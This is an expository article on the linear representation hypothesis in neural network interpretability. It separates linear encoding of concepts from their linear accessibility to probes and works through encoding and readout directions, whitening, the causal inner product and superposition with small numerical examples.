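# Linear Encoding and Linear Accessibility of Concepts in Neural Network Activations

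## Concepts, activations and two different claims of linearity

A neural network passes an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, through a sequence of layers. Each layer produces a list of d numbers called its activation vector, y. In language models d, the number of activation dimensions, is often a few thousand. Nobody assigns meanings to the entries of y, which result from training. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how networks arrive at their outputs, therefore have to work out afterwards how y represents the properties of an input.

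A concept is one such property with a numerical value, for example whether a text is a question, how positive its sentiment is, or whether it is about dogs. The value of concept i is z_i, and the values of all m concepts together form the vector z. Many papers say "feature" or "latent" instead, and they disagree about which properties count. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. It leans towards the last without committing to it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses the first, which is the most permissive. It defines a concept as a function of the input text alone, so a concept has a value whether or not any network encodes it.

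Since y is a list of d numbers, it is also a point in a d-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector in that space. To compute the inner product of two vectors, ⟨b, y⟩, we multiply their matching entries and add the results. For b = (2, −1) and y = (3, 4), it is 6 − 4 = 2. The inner product is a weighted sum of the activations with fixed weights b, which is also what a neuron in the next layer computes before it applies its nonlinearity. A linear probe is a classifier or regression built on one such inner product. Researchers fit its weights to activations from labelled inputs, such as texts about dogs and texts about other things, and leave the network unchanged.

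The idea that concepts correspond to directions became prominent with word embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to single words. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". The pattern was inconsistent. GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, scored 75% on one test of such analogies and below 30% on a larger one, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026). Researchers nevertheless extended the idea to the inner layers of networks, under the name "linear representation hypothesis". Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

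### One hypothesis, two claims

In its short form the hypothesis is that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Garg and colleagues split it into two claims. The first, which they call linear representation, is linear encoding:

y = Wz = z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2 + … + z_m w_m

Here W is a d × m matrix. Its i-th column, w_i, is the encoding direction of concept i, the vector that the concept adds to the activations in proportion to its value. Two inputs with the same concept values must then produce the same activation vector. The claim is only that the step from concept values to activations is linear. The network as a whole can still be nonlinear and, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the concepts themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input.

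The second claim is linear accessibility. Fix a set S of inputs and a tolerance ε. Concept i is linearly accessible if there is one fixed vector b_i, its readout direction, such that

|⟨b_i, y⟩ − z_i| < ε for every input in S.

Linear encoding requires a network's activations to be sums of concept directions, regardless of how they are decoded. Linear accessibility instead constrains the decoder, the procedure that recovers concept values from activations. The decoder must compute each value as a single weighted sum of the activations, with the same weights for all inputs.

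Putting the first formula into the second shows what stands between them. If y = Wz, then

⟨b_i, y⟩ = z_i ⟨b_i, w_i⟩ + the sum over all other concepts j of z_j ⟨b_i, w_j⟩.

A good readout direction makes ⟨b_i, w_i⟩ close to 1 and keeps the remaining sum small. That sum is interference, the contribution of other active concepts to the reading of concept i. How small it can be depends on sparsity and on whether m exceeds d. Sparsity is the assumption that at most k of the m concepts are active (nonzero) on any one input. This is plausible for language, since any one sentence involves very few of the possible concepts. If m exceeds d, the layer encodes more concepts than it has dimensions. The concepts are then said to be in superposition, and their encoding directions cannot all be orthogonal.

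Concepts can be linearly encoded without being linearly accessible, even with only two concepts and one dimension. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the encoding y = z_1 − z_2, in which the first concept raises the single activation and the second lowers it. Suppose each concept is 0 or 1 and the two are never active together. Then y is 1, −1 or 0, and each value identifies which concept, if any, is active. A linear readout multiplies y by a fixed number b, so it returns b when the first concept is active and −b when the second is. To read the first concept correctly, it would have to return 1 and 0. The best choice is b = ½, which is off by ½ in both cases. A decoder that replaces negative numbers with zero (the ReLU function, common inside networks) reads the first concept perfectly.

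A concept can also be linearly accessible without being linearly encoded. Suppose a two-dimensional layer produces y = (z, z²) for a single concept z. The readout direction (1, 0) returns z exactly, although y is not z times any fixed vector. Counting z² as a second concept would make the encoding linear, and Elhage and colleagues concede that, in general, whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the concepts to be.

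### How the two claims ran together

Part of the confusion goes back to the paper that made the hypothesis popular, in which Elhage and colleagues list three reasons why networks might favour linear representations. One is that they make features "linearly accessible". Each layer consists of a linear function followed by a nonlinearity, so a neuron in the next layer can select a linearly represented concept and be consistently excited or inhibited by it. Garg and colleagues quote this passage as an example of treating the two claims as equivalent. Their criticism of the passage is fair, but slightly harsh on the paper as a whole, which goes on to explain that in superposition one active concept looks like slight activity in several others, and that the network has to tolerate this interference or filter it out. A concept that needs this filtering before it can be read is linearly encoded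 but not linearly accessible.

Researchers who used probes reasoned in the opposite direction, from successful readout to encoding. In 2016, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained linear classifiers on the layers of vision networks and measured accessibility, finding that the classifiers could extract the content of an image more easily from deeper layers. The probing literature that followed, which Lee and colleagues summarise, addressed several related confusions. John Hewitt and Percy Liang warned in 2019 that a powerful probe may learn the task by itself instead of revealing existing structure. In 2020, Tiago Pimentel and colleagues distinguished the presence of information from its linear decodability, and a year later Jennifer White and colleagues recovered sentence structure more accurately with a nonlinear probe than with comparable linear ones. These studies examined what a decoder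 can extract from a representation, which is a different question from whether the representation is a sum of concept directions. When the hypothesis that it is such a sum took hold, researchers began to use probe results as evidence for it.

An early example comes from a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Neel Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 that linear probes for black against white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99% at the fourth layer. Probe accuracy can therefore depend heavily on which concept is chosen. Both figures measure how well a probe can separate the pieces, but they don't test whether the activations have the form Wz.

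Recent papers still differ over which claim they mean. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises the hypothesis purely as encoding, with the activation vector as a sum of concept vectors. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) does the same and defines recovery separately, according to whether a linear decoder suffices. By contrast, *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, starts from the hypothesis but also assumes that a single linear projection can read any type of attribute, such as colour or material. That may well be true of the attributes in question, but it does not follow from y = Wz. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) complain that the distinction is "routinely overlooked", and this evidence gives their complaint some support.

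### Competing definitions

The survey by Lee and colleagues collects the main formulations of the hypothesis. It covers the original statement about directions and two works from 2024. In an essay, Lewis Smith distinguished a strong version (all concepts that a network uses are directions) from a weak one (some are). In a paper, Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch gave three definitions based on pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". The table sorts these formulations by the claim they make.

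| Formulation | What has to hold | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | Each concept has a direction, and active concepts add up | Encoding |
| Smith, strong and weak | All concepts, or some, are directions | Encoding |
| Park and colleagues, subspace | All pairs for a concept differ along a shared direction | Encoding of a change in the concept |
| Park and colleagues, measurement | A linear probe measures the concept | Accessibility |
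| Park and colleagues, intervention | Adding a vector changes the concept | Encoding, plus an effect on the output |
| Linear separability | A flat boundary divides inputs with the concept from inputs without it | Accessibility of presence only |
| Lee and colleagues, formation | A linear map plus a constant predicts the concept with a small average loss | Accessibility on average |

Smith's strong version has counterexamples, such as the circular arrangements that researchers have found for the days of the week in language models. The weak version is hard to refute because it covers only "some" concepts, so a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of them.

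Park and colleagues come closest to formally connecting the two claims. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) credits them with showing that their probing and steering definitions agree under a suitable "causal inner product", which is defined so that concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal. The result is narrower than such citations suggest. Lee and colleagues object that the derivation covers only the final layer, where the network turns y into probabilities for the next word. There the logarithm of the odds between "queen" and "king" is, by construction, an inner product of y with a fixed vector. This is not guaranteed in the middle layers, where most probing and steering takes place.

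Lee and colleagues' own definition ties every claim to one model, one layer, one concept and one distribution of inputs, which makes it testable. It also separates the formation of a representation from its use by the rest of the network. Under this definition, a concept is "linearly represented" if a linear map plus a constant predicts it with a small expected loss, but the activations need not be a sum. So in 2026, "linearly represented" means encoding in Garg and colleagues' paper and accessibility in the survey of the field.

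### Why the difference matters in practice

Steering changes a network's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. Linear encoding justifies this. If y = Wz, then y + αw_i is exactly the activation vector the network would have produced if concept i had been larger by α and everything else the same. This argument does not involve a readout, and it does not guarantee that later layers will respond as intended. Detecting a concept with a probe relies instead on linear accessibility, which requires a b_i that keeps interference low.

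Experimental results give reason to doubt a common assumption in steering papers, that the same direction can be used both to detect a concept and to steer the model. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) makes this assumption when it describes truthfulness, sentiment and refusal as directions that researchers can both probe and manipulate. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tested linear probes restricted to the directions in activation space with the largest effect on later computation. Across 50 concepts, these probes worked substantially better for steering than ordinary probes and detected the concepts almost as well. The ordinary probes had evidently picked up directions that predict a concept but do little to produce it.

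Superposition also complicates steering. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) observes that three independent concepts cannot stay orthogonal in two dimensions, and concludes that changing one inevitably affects the others. This effect arises when the concepts are read linearly. Adding αw_i changes only concept i in the sum Wz, but it shifts the linear reading of any other concept j by α⟨b_j, w_i⟩, which affects any later neuron that relies on that reading.

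### What "accessible" can mean

Claims that a concept is linearly accessible can themselves differ, for example in the tolerance ε. Exact access means ε = 0, so interference has to cancel completely. Approximate access lets many small overlaps remain, as long as their total stays below ε.

Authors also differ over the inputs on which the readout must work. Garg and colleagues require the error to stay below ε for every combination of at most k active concepts, so a single bad combination counts as failure, however rare it is. Prieto and colleagues average over the data and require the readout to explain at least a share 1 − ε of the variance in the concept's value. With averages, the choice of score can change the verdict. Take the encoding y = z_1 − z_2 again, now with each concept active independently with probability p. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout, even with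 a constant added, explains half of each concept's variance, whatever p is. At p = 0.01 its mean squared error is about 0.005, which seems very small, but always guessing the average gives only about 0.01.

Recovering the value z_i is harder than detecting whether concept i is active, because detection only requires ⟨b_i, y⟩ to fall on the correct side of a threshold. In the one-dimensional example where the two concepts are never active together, the rule "y is greater than ½" detects the first concept without error, but any fixed readout of its value has an error of at least ½ for some inputs.

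Linear accessibility can concern one concept or all of them at once. Suppose a two-dimensional layer encodes three concepts as y = (z_1 − z_2, z_3). Projecting y onto the direction (0, 1) recovers the third concept exactly, but the first two share a dimension and interfere with each other. The theorems of Garg and colleagues on how many dimensions a layer needs cover all m concepts at once, with a readout direction for each. Monitoring a network for a single concept requires only one readout direction b_i, and a proof that no linear map can recover all m concepts does not settle whether that one can be recovered.

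## Encoding and readout directions when the map can be inverted

Linear encoding guarantees exact linear accessibility if no encoding direction is a weighted sum of the others. The matrix W then has full column rank, so different concept values always produce different activations. This condition requires m ≤ d because a d-dimensional space can have at most d independent directions.

If m = d, W is square and has an inverse. The product W⁻¹y returns every concept value exactly, and row i of W⁻¹ is the readout direction b_i. If m is smaller than d, the pseudoinverse W⁺ = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ does the same job, because W⁺W = (WᵀW)⁻¹WᵀW is the identity matrix. Entry by entry, this means that

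⟨b_i, w_i⟩ = 1, and ⟨b_i, w_j⟩ = 0 for every other concept j.

Interference is therefore zero for all concept values, however many concepts are active. When m < d, more than one b_i works, because adding a vector orthogonal to all the encoding directions changes none of the readings. The pseudoinverse gives the shortest b_i.

Linear decision boundaries also stay linear. Suppose a classifier compares a weighted sum of the concept values, with weights a_1, …, a_m, to a threshold. Because z_i = ⟨b_i, y⟩, that sum equals ⟨a_1 b_1 + … + a_m b_m, y⟩, so the classifier is also linear in the activations. Conversely, any linear rule ⟨c, y⟩ > t on the activations is a linear rule on the concepts, with weight ⟨c, w_i⟩ on concept i. A linear probe on the activations can therefore separate the same groups of inputs as a linear probe on the concept values. Neither can implement a rule such as "exactly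 one of concepts 1 and 2 is active".

If m = d, linear accessibility also implies linear encoding. When fixed readouts recover d independently varying concepts exactly, the matrix of readouts is invertible, and its inverse gives y as a sum of concept directions, each scaled by the value of its concept. The layer y = (z, z²) from the previous section was linearly accessible without being linearly encoded because it had one concept and two dimensions, so the readout could ignore the second coordinate, z².

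Language models presumably have far more concepts than dimensions, so W as a whole cannot have full column rank. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by working with pairs of texts. One of its examples pairs a pretty, pink, round, matte frame with an ugly, grey, round, metallic one. Subtracting one activation vector from the other cancels every concept the two texts share, such as "round" in this example, so only the concepts that can change within a pair need independent encoding directions.

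They then train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, on these differences. They prove that its encoder learns the pseudoinverse for the varying concepts, up to an invertible mixing of them. Requiring each pair to involve few changes leaves only the order and scale of the concepts undetermined, as long as the changes come in diverse enough combinations. Two concepts that always change together would remain mixed. The resulting readouts are exact only for differences. On a single activation vector, they would also pick up concepts that stayed fixed within pairs, wherever the directions of those concepts overlap with those of the varying ones.

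### Two concepts in two dimensions

When the map can be inverted, linear encoding and linear accessibility coincide, but the encoding direction w_i and the readout direction b_i usually differ. The pseudoinverse readouts are the columns of W(WᵀW)⁻¹, which equals W only if WᵀW is the identity, meaning that the encoding directions are orthonormal (of length 1 and at right angles to each other).

For example, the encoding directions w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1 and are about 53° apart. Inverting W gives the readout directions b_1 = (1, −0.75) and b_2 = (0, 1.25). An input with concept values (2, 1) produces y = 2w_1 + w_2 = (2.6, 0.8). Reading out with b_1 recovers the first concept's value, ⟨b_1, y⟩ = 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, whereas projecting y onto w_1 gives 2.6.

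| Operation on the activations | With w_1 | With b_1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product with y | z_1 + 0.6 z_2 | z_1 |
| Change in (z_1, z_2) from adding the vector to y | (1, 0) | (1.5625, −0.9375) |

The second row comes from applying W⁻¹ to the added vector. Steering with b_1 raises concept 1 but also lowers concept 2. Scaling b_1 down until concept 1 rises by exactly 1 would still lower concept 2 by 0.6.

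Garg and colleagues draw the same kind of arrangement for the concepts "cat" and "happy". The two encoding directions are not orthogonal, but both readouts are perfect because each concept's readout direction is orthogonal to the other's encoding direction. They suggest that this clears up a confusion about sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a few learned directions. These networks have one vector per concept in the encoder and another in the decoder, and it was unclear which was the concept's "true" direction. On their account, a concept has one direction for encoding and one for readout, and the two need not match.

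Tilting the readout away from w_1 has a cost, however. Since ⟨b_1, w_1⟩ = 1, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is 1 divided by the product of their lengths. Here b_1 has length 1.25 and lies about 37° from w_1. For two encoding directions of length 1 with inner product c, each readout direction has length 1/√(1 − c²). At c = 0.99 this is about 7, so a small random disturbance in the activations comes out roughly seven times as large in the reading. Exact accessibility can therefore be fragile even when m ≤ d. (In superposition, Garg and colleagues show, the two directions for a concept can even be almost orthogonal.)

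Removing a concept without changing the others takes both its readout vector and its encoding vector. Subtracting ⟨b_1, y⟩w_1 from y = (2.6, 0.8) leaves (0.6, 0.8), which is w_2, so the concept values are now (0, 1). A common shortcut is to project out w_1 by subtracting ⟨w_1, y⟩w_1, which uses w_1 both to read the concept and to change it. This leaves (0, 0.8), which corresponds to concept values of (−0.6, 1), so concept 1 is now negative instead of zero.

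Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, discuss a prominent case in which one vector was used in two ways. Andy Arditi and colleagues computed a vector for refusal, a model's tendency to decline requests. They added it to the activations in one intervention and projected it out in another, and reported both results as evidence for a single refusal direction. Both interventions were effective. Yao and colleagues do not call either operation invalid, but they point out that the two rest on different assumptions. The vector's length matters when researchers add it but not when they project it out. Projection also depends on the other active concepts. As the example above shows, it removes exactly the right amount only if they are orthogonal to the vector.

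### A test for a single concept

Concept i is exactly accessible on all inputs if and only if w_i lies outside the span of the other encoding directions (the set of all their weighted sums). So a monitor for a single concept does not need W to have full column rank.

To prove this, suppose first that some readout b returns z_i exactly on every input. When concept j alone is active with value 1, the activation vector is w_j, so ⟨b, w_i⟩ = 1 and ⟨b, w_j⟩ = 0 for every j ≠ i. If w_i were a weighted sum of the other directions, ⟨b, w_i⟩ would be the same weighted sum of zeros, which contradicts ⟨b, w_i⟩ = 1.

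If w_i lies outside the span, subtracting its projection onto the span leaves a nonzero remainder r. This remainder is orthogonal to every other encoding direction, and ⟨r, w_i⟩ = |r|², so b_i = r/|r|² meets both conditions. In the two-concept example, r = w_1 − 0.6w_2 = (0.64, −0.48) and |r|² = 0.64, which gives b_1 = (1, −0.75) again.

The proof also shows how sensitive the readout is to noise, since b_i has length 1/|r|. A concept whose encoding direction lies barely outside the span of the others still passes the test, but |r| is then small, so its readout greatly amplifies noise.

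This argument also holds when m > d. In the layer y = (z_1 − z_2, z_3) from the previous section, w_3 = (0, 1) meets the condition because it lies outside the span of the other directions. The directions w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (−1, 0) do not, because they are multiples of each other. All m concepts meet the condition only when W has full column rank.

Sparsity does not change the result. The first half of the proof uses only inputs with a single active concept, so a concept that fails the test has no exact linear readout even if no two concepts are ever active together. Sparsity can help only if the readout can have some error or the decoder can be nonlinear.

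### Estimating the two directions from data

In practice, researchers don't know W. They have activations for many inputs and labels for some concepts, so they can fit a regression from concepts to activations or from activations to concepts. Neuroscientists have long faced the same choice with brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) worked out how the two fits are related. They distinguish forward models, which predict the measurements from the underlying brain processes, from backward models, which predict the processes from the measurements. The vectors of a forward model, which they call patterns, are encoding directions, and those of a backward model, which they call filters, are readout directions.

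Their simplest example has two sensors. One picks up the signal of interest plus the patient's heartbeat, and the other picks up only the heartbeat. The best filter, (1, −1), removes the heartbeat by subtracting the second sensor from the first, so both sensors get weights of equal size. The pattern is (1, 0), because the signal is present only at the first sensor. The filter is needed to decode a paralysed patient's intentions by computer, but a surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern and could remove the wrong tissue by relying on the filter.

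The general relation follows from ordinary least squares. Measure all values as deviations from their averages, and let y = Wz plus noise that is uncorrelated with the concepts. Write C for the covariance matrix of the activations. Then:

- Regressing activations on concepts gives Cov(y, z) Cov(z)⁻¹ = W Cov(z) Cov(z)⁻¹ = W. The coefficients are the encoding directions.
- Regressing concepts on activations gives B = C⁻¹ Cov(y, z) = C⁻¹W Cov(z). Its columns are the readout directions.

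If the concepts are uncorrelated, Cov(z) is diagonal and the second formula becomes

b_i = Var(z_i) C⁻¹w_i.

The best readout direction is therefore the encoding direction multiplied by the inverse covariance of the activations. In the two-concept example, if the concepts are uncorrelated with variance 1 and there is no noise, the covariance C = WWᵀ has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Then C⁻¹w_1 is (1, −0.75), which is the b_1 found earlier by inverting W. When there is no noise and W is square, B is the same even if the concepts are correlated.

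Adding independent noise of variance 1 to each activation changes the best readout for concept 1 to about (0.45, −0.13), which is 16° from w_1 instead of 37°. This readout lets through some interference from concept 2 but amplifies the noise less. A probe's weights therefore depend on the noise and the other concepts as well as on the concept it was trained to detect.

Haufe and colleagues also derive the reverse conversion, from readouts to encoding directions: W = C B Cov(ẑ)⁻¹, where ẑ = Bᵀy are the outputs of the readouts. For a single probe b, the direction is Cb, the covariance of each activation with the probe's output. In the example, Cb_1 = (1, 0), which is w_1. The pseudoinverse can't replace this conversion, because the pseudoinverse of a single probe is the same vector rescaled and so still gives the readout direction.

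Haufe and colleagues simulated recordings from 64 sensors in which 10% of the data was signal, 60% was a distractor and 30% was noise. Over 100 datasets, the weights of an ordinary linear classifier had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, improved this to 0.65 or 0.76 depending on the penalty. After conversion, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99. The simulated data followed the linear model by design, so the results illustrate how misleading raw weights can be when the model holds, but are not evidence that brains or language models follow it. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies the same conversion to magnetic recordings, because a decoder can put weight on sources that carry no signal just to cancel correlated noise.

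In the simulation, the plain covariance between each sensor and the class label recovered the pattern as well as the converted classifiers did. For a concept that is either present or absent, this covariance is proportional to the difference in means, which is the average activation vector with the concept minus the average without it. Yao and colleagues list difference-in-means among the standard ways to find a steering direction to add to activations. Because it is a forward regression on one concept and a linear probe is a backward regression, the two methods should give different vectors on the same labelled data, even if the network encodes the concept perfectly linearly.

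A difference in means equals w_i only if the other concepts are balanced between the two groups. If the two concepts in the example have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, regressing the activations on concept 1 alone gives w_1 + 0.5w_2 = (1.3, 0.4). Converting a single probe produces the same mixture. Including both concepts in the regression recovers w_1, but this approach requires labels for every concept correlated with the target, which are hard to get for a language model. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that most of the methods they discuss cannot separate correlated processes.

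### Whitening and changes of coordinates

For uncorrelated concepts, the encoding and readout directions align if multiplying by C changes the lengths of vectors but not their directions. Haufe and colleagues state the condition as uncorrelated measurement channels, but the channels also need equal variances, because otherwise C stretches some entries of a vector more than others.

Whitening produces this situation artificially by replacing y with C^(−1/2)y, whose covariance matrix is the identity. If the concepts are uncorrelated and have variance 1, whitening makes the encoding directions orthonormal, and the encoding and readout directions of concept i both become C^(−1/2)w_i. In the example, w_1 and b_1 both become about (0.95, −0.32), and w_2 and b_2 both become about (0.32, 0.95). If the concepts are correlated, whitening does not make the encoding directions orthonormal, and the readout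 directions still differ from them.

A single transformation can make an encoding direction and a readout direction coincide because it acts on them differently. If we replace y with Ty for some invertible matrix T, the encoding direction w_i becomes Tw_i, since it is part of the sum that makes up y. The readout direction b_i must become (T⁻¹)ᵀb_i to keep its inner product with the activations the same as before. In the example, doubling the first activation turns w_1 into (2, 0) and b_1 into (0.5, −0.75). Their inner product is still 1, but the angle between them grows from 37° to 56°.

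Yao and colleagues use this difference to prove that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule for turning readout directions into encoding directions that is consistent under every invertible change of coordinates is the one that sends everything to zero. Matching the two kinds of vector therefore requires first choosing an inner product, which defines lengths and right angles. Whitening is one such choice. Using a probe's weights as a steering vector implicitly chooses the inner product of the raw activations. Regularised probes involve a similar choice, because a penalty on the squared length of the weights depends on the coordinates.

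Networks have no natural coordinates in some places, so this is hard to dismiss as a matter of notation. An attention head, the part of a language model that moves information between words, compares query and key vectors by their inner products. Yao and colleagues note that, in standard dot-product attention, multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by the transpose of its inverse leaves every output of the model unchanged. The angle between two query directions therefore depends on the particular weights that training produced, and another network that computes exactly the same function could have a different angle.

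### The causal inner product

The final layer of a language model has the same freedom. The model gives each candidate word a score ⟨y, u⟩, where u is that word's vector, and converts the scores into probabilities. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, observe that transforming all word vectors by an invertible matrix and the activations by its inverse transpose leaves every probability unchanged. Training depends only on the probabilities, so it cannot determine which inner product to use. They propose choosing one based on which concepts can vary independently.

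They define the two directions of a concept using pairs that differ only in that concept. Pairs of words give the readout direction. If the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king" points the same way as "woman" minus "man", their shared direction is b_i, and ⟨b_i, y⟩ is proportional to the log odds of "queen" against "king". Pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", give the encoding direction w_i.

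Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, since each combination has its own word, as in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". The choice between English and French is not separable from the choice between English and Russian. Park and colleagues prove that ⟨b_i, w_i⟩ is positive and that ⟨b_j, w_i⟩ = 0 for every concept j that is separable from i. Apart from scale, these conditions define the inverse of W.

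A causal inner product replaces ⟨a, b⟩ with aᵀMb, where M is a positive definite matrix chosen so that b_iᵀMb_j = 0 for every pair of separable concepts i and j. Multiplying a concept's readout direction by M then gives its encoding direction. The ordinary inner product of Mb_i with b_j is zero for every concept j separable from i, and its inner product with b_i is positive. The encoding direction w_i has the same properties. If the readout directions of concept i and d − 1 concepts separable from it span the space, only one direction has these properties, so Mb_i and w_i point the same way. In the two-concept example, M = WWᵀ works because it makes b_1 and b_2 orthogonal under the new inner product and sends b_1 to w_1.

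The assumption about d − 1 further concepts places the theorem in the invertible case. The theorem cannot extend to superposition among mutually separable concepts, because at most d nonzero vectors in d dimensions can be orthogonal to one another, whatever the inner product. If a language model has tens of thousands of concepts that vary freely and only a few thousand dimensions, no causal inner product can cover all of them.

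Finding M directly would require the directions of many concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of separable concepts are uncorrelated. Learning that a random word is French, for instance, reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. On their poster, Park, Choe and Veitch give the estimate M = Cov(u)⁻¹, the inverse covariance of the word vectors. This is whitening again, but of the word vectors instead of the activations. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models (2026)* presents the causal inner product this way, as a change of coordinates after which the ordinary inner product suffices.

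Two methods convert a readout direction b_i into an encoding direction. Haufe and colleagues multiply b_i by the covariance of the activations, and Park and colleagues multiply it by the inverse covariance of the word vectors. The methods agree only if both matrices map b_i to the same direction, which neither derivation guarantees. The second method has a practical advantage because it needs only word pairs to produce steering vectors, and suitable pairs of prompts are hard to find.

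Park and colleagues found that, in the language model LLaMA-2, separable concepts were close to orthogonal under the estimated inner product. However, Lee and colleagues cite later work showing that whitening can make even random vectors nearly orthogonal. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, reports that the orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. These results don't affect the theorem, but they make near-orthogonality weak evidence that the estimated M is the right one. Steering provides a more demanding test. If M is right, adding Mb_i to the activations should shift the odds for concept i without changing the odds for any concept separable from it.

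## What happens when concepts outnumber dimensions

If m is greater than d, the columns of W cannot all be linearly independent, so some nonzero concept vector v satisfies Wv = 0. The vectors that W maps to zero form its kernel, which has at least m − d dimensions. For a layer that encodes a million concepts in 4,096 dimensions, the kernel has at least 995,904 dimensions.

Adding a nonzero kernel vector v to the concept values z leaves the activations y unchanged, because W(z + v) = Wz + Wv = Wz. A decoder receives only y, so it must return the same answer for z and z + v, and at least one of those answers is wrong. If the concepts can take arbitrary values, then no decoder, linear or nonlinear, can recover them.

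*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* applies this argument to steering. It writes the difference between two activation vectors as a sum of concept directions, each with its own strength. With more than d directions, many sets of strengths give the same difference, so the paper concludes that the difference vector cannot reliably predict how a particular text will respond to steering. In an experiment on Gemma-2B-IT, texts with similar difference vectors did not start to express a concept at similar steering strengths (the correlation was −0.034). This fits the argument but is weak evidence for it, since a nonlinear response in later layers could also remove the correlation. The argument also allows any combination of concept strengths. If each text involves only a few concepts, so does their difference, and the concept strengths may then be unique.

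One explanation for why networks would encode concepts linearly does not cover the case m > d, where the encoding must have a nonzero kernel. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) builds on a theorem by Patrik Reizinger and colleagues about networks trained to classify. Under the theorem's assumptions, the best possible network maps the variables behind the data linearly to activations. One of those assumptions is that m = d, but Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that real networks probably have far more concepts than dimensions.

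### Sparse concepts and folding

Requiring sparsity rules out almost all possible concept vectors. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", which involves tennis, two players, a championship match, England and a decisive victory. Nearly every other concept has a value of zero.

The support of an input is the set of concepts active on it. All concept vectors with the same k active concepts lie in one k-dimensional subspace of concept space, where y is a weighted sum of only k encoding directions. If those directions are linearly independent, the encoding is invertible on that subspace, as in the previous section, and fixed readout directions recover every value exactly. A linear decoder is therefore enough when the support is known in advance.

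W folds all the pieces into the same d-dimensional space, but each piece has its own inverse. The readout for concept i on one piece only has to cancel the other concepts active there, so it generally differs from the readout for concept i on another piece. With 1,000 concepts and three active at once, there are 166,167,000 pieces, one for each set of three concepts.

When the number of concepts m exceeds the number of dimensions d, no single linear map can recover the values of all m concepts exactly from the activations. Such a map would have to return the right values when each concept is active alone, so BᵀW would have to be the m × m identity matrix, where the columns of W are the encoding directions and the columns of B are the readout directions b_i. This is impossible because the identity has rank m, while BᵀW has rank at most d because the signal passes through d activations.

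### Three concepts in two dimensions

Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate folding with three concepts, of which two are active, in a two-dimensional activation space. The calculation is easiest when the encoding directions have length 1 and are 120° apart:

w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (−1/2, √3/2), w_3 = (−1/2, −√3/2).

Suppose each of the three concepts has a value between 0 and 1, and at most two are nonzero. The possible concept vectors then form three squares that share a corner at the origin, like the floor and two walls at the corner of a room. W maps these squares onto a plane, where each becomes a rhombus. The three rhombi fill a regular hexagon and touch only along their edges, so we can recover the concept vector from any point in the hexagon.

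The two activations are

y_1 = z_1 − (z_2 + z_3)/2 and y_2 = (√3/2)(z_2 − z_3).

On the piece where concepts 1 and 2 are active, z_3 = 0, so the second equation gives z_2 = 2y_2/√3. Substituting this into the first gives z_1 = y_1 + z_2/2 = y_1 + y_2/√3. On the piece with concepts 1 and 3, z_2 = 0, so z_3 = −2y_2/√3 and z_1 = y_1 − y_2/√3. On the piece with concepts 2 and 3, z_1 = 0.

| Active concepts | Position of y | Value of z_1 | Readout direction for concept 1 |
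|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Between w_1 and w_2 | y_1 + y_2/√3 | (1, 0.58) |
| 1 and 3 | Between w_1 and w_3 | y_1 − y_2/√3 | (1, −0.58) |
| 2 and 3 | Between w_2 and w_3 | 0 | (0, 0) |

Since y_2 is positive or zero on the first piece and negative or zero on the second, both formulas become

z_1 = y_1 + |y_2|/√3.

On the third piece, y_1 + |y_2|/√3 equals minus the smaller of z_2 and z_3, so it is never positive. Replacing negative values with zero therefore gives one formula for the whole hexagon: z_1 = max(0, y_1 + |y_2|/√3). By symmetry, the other two concepts have similar formulas. The decoder is exact, and the absolute value makes it nonlinear across the two pieces that contain concept 1.

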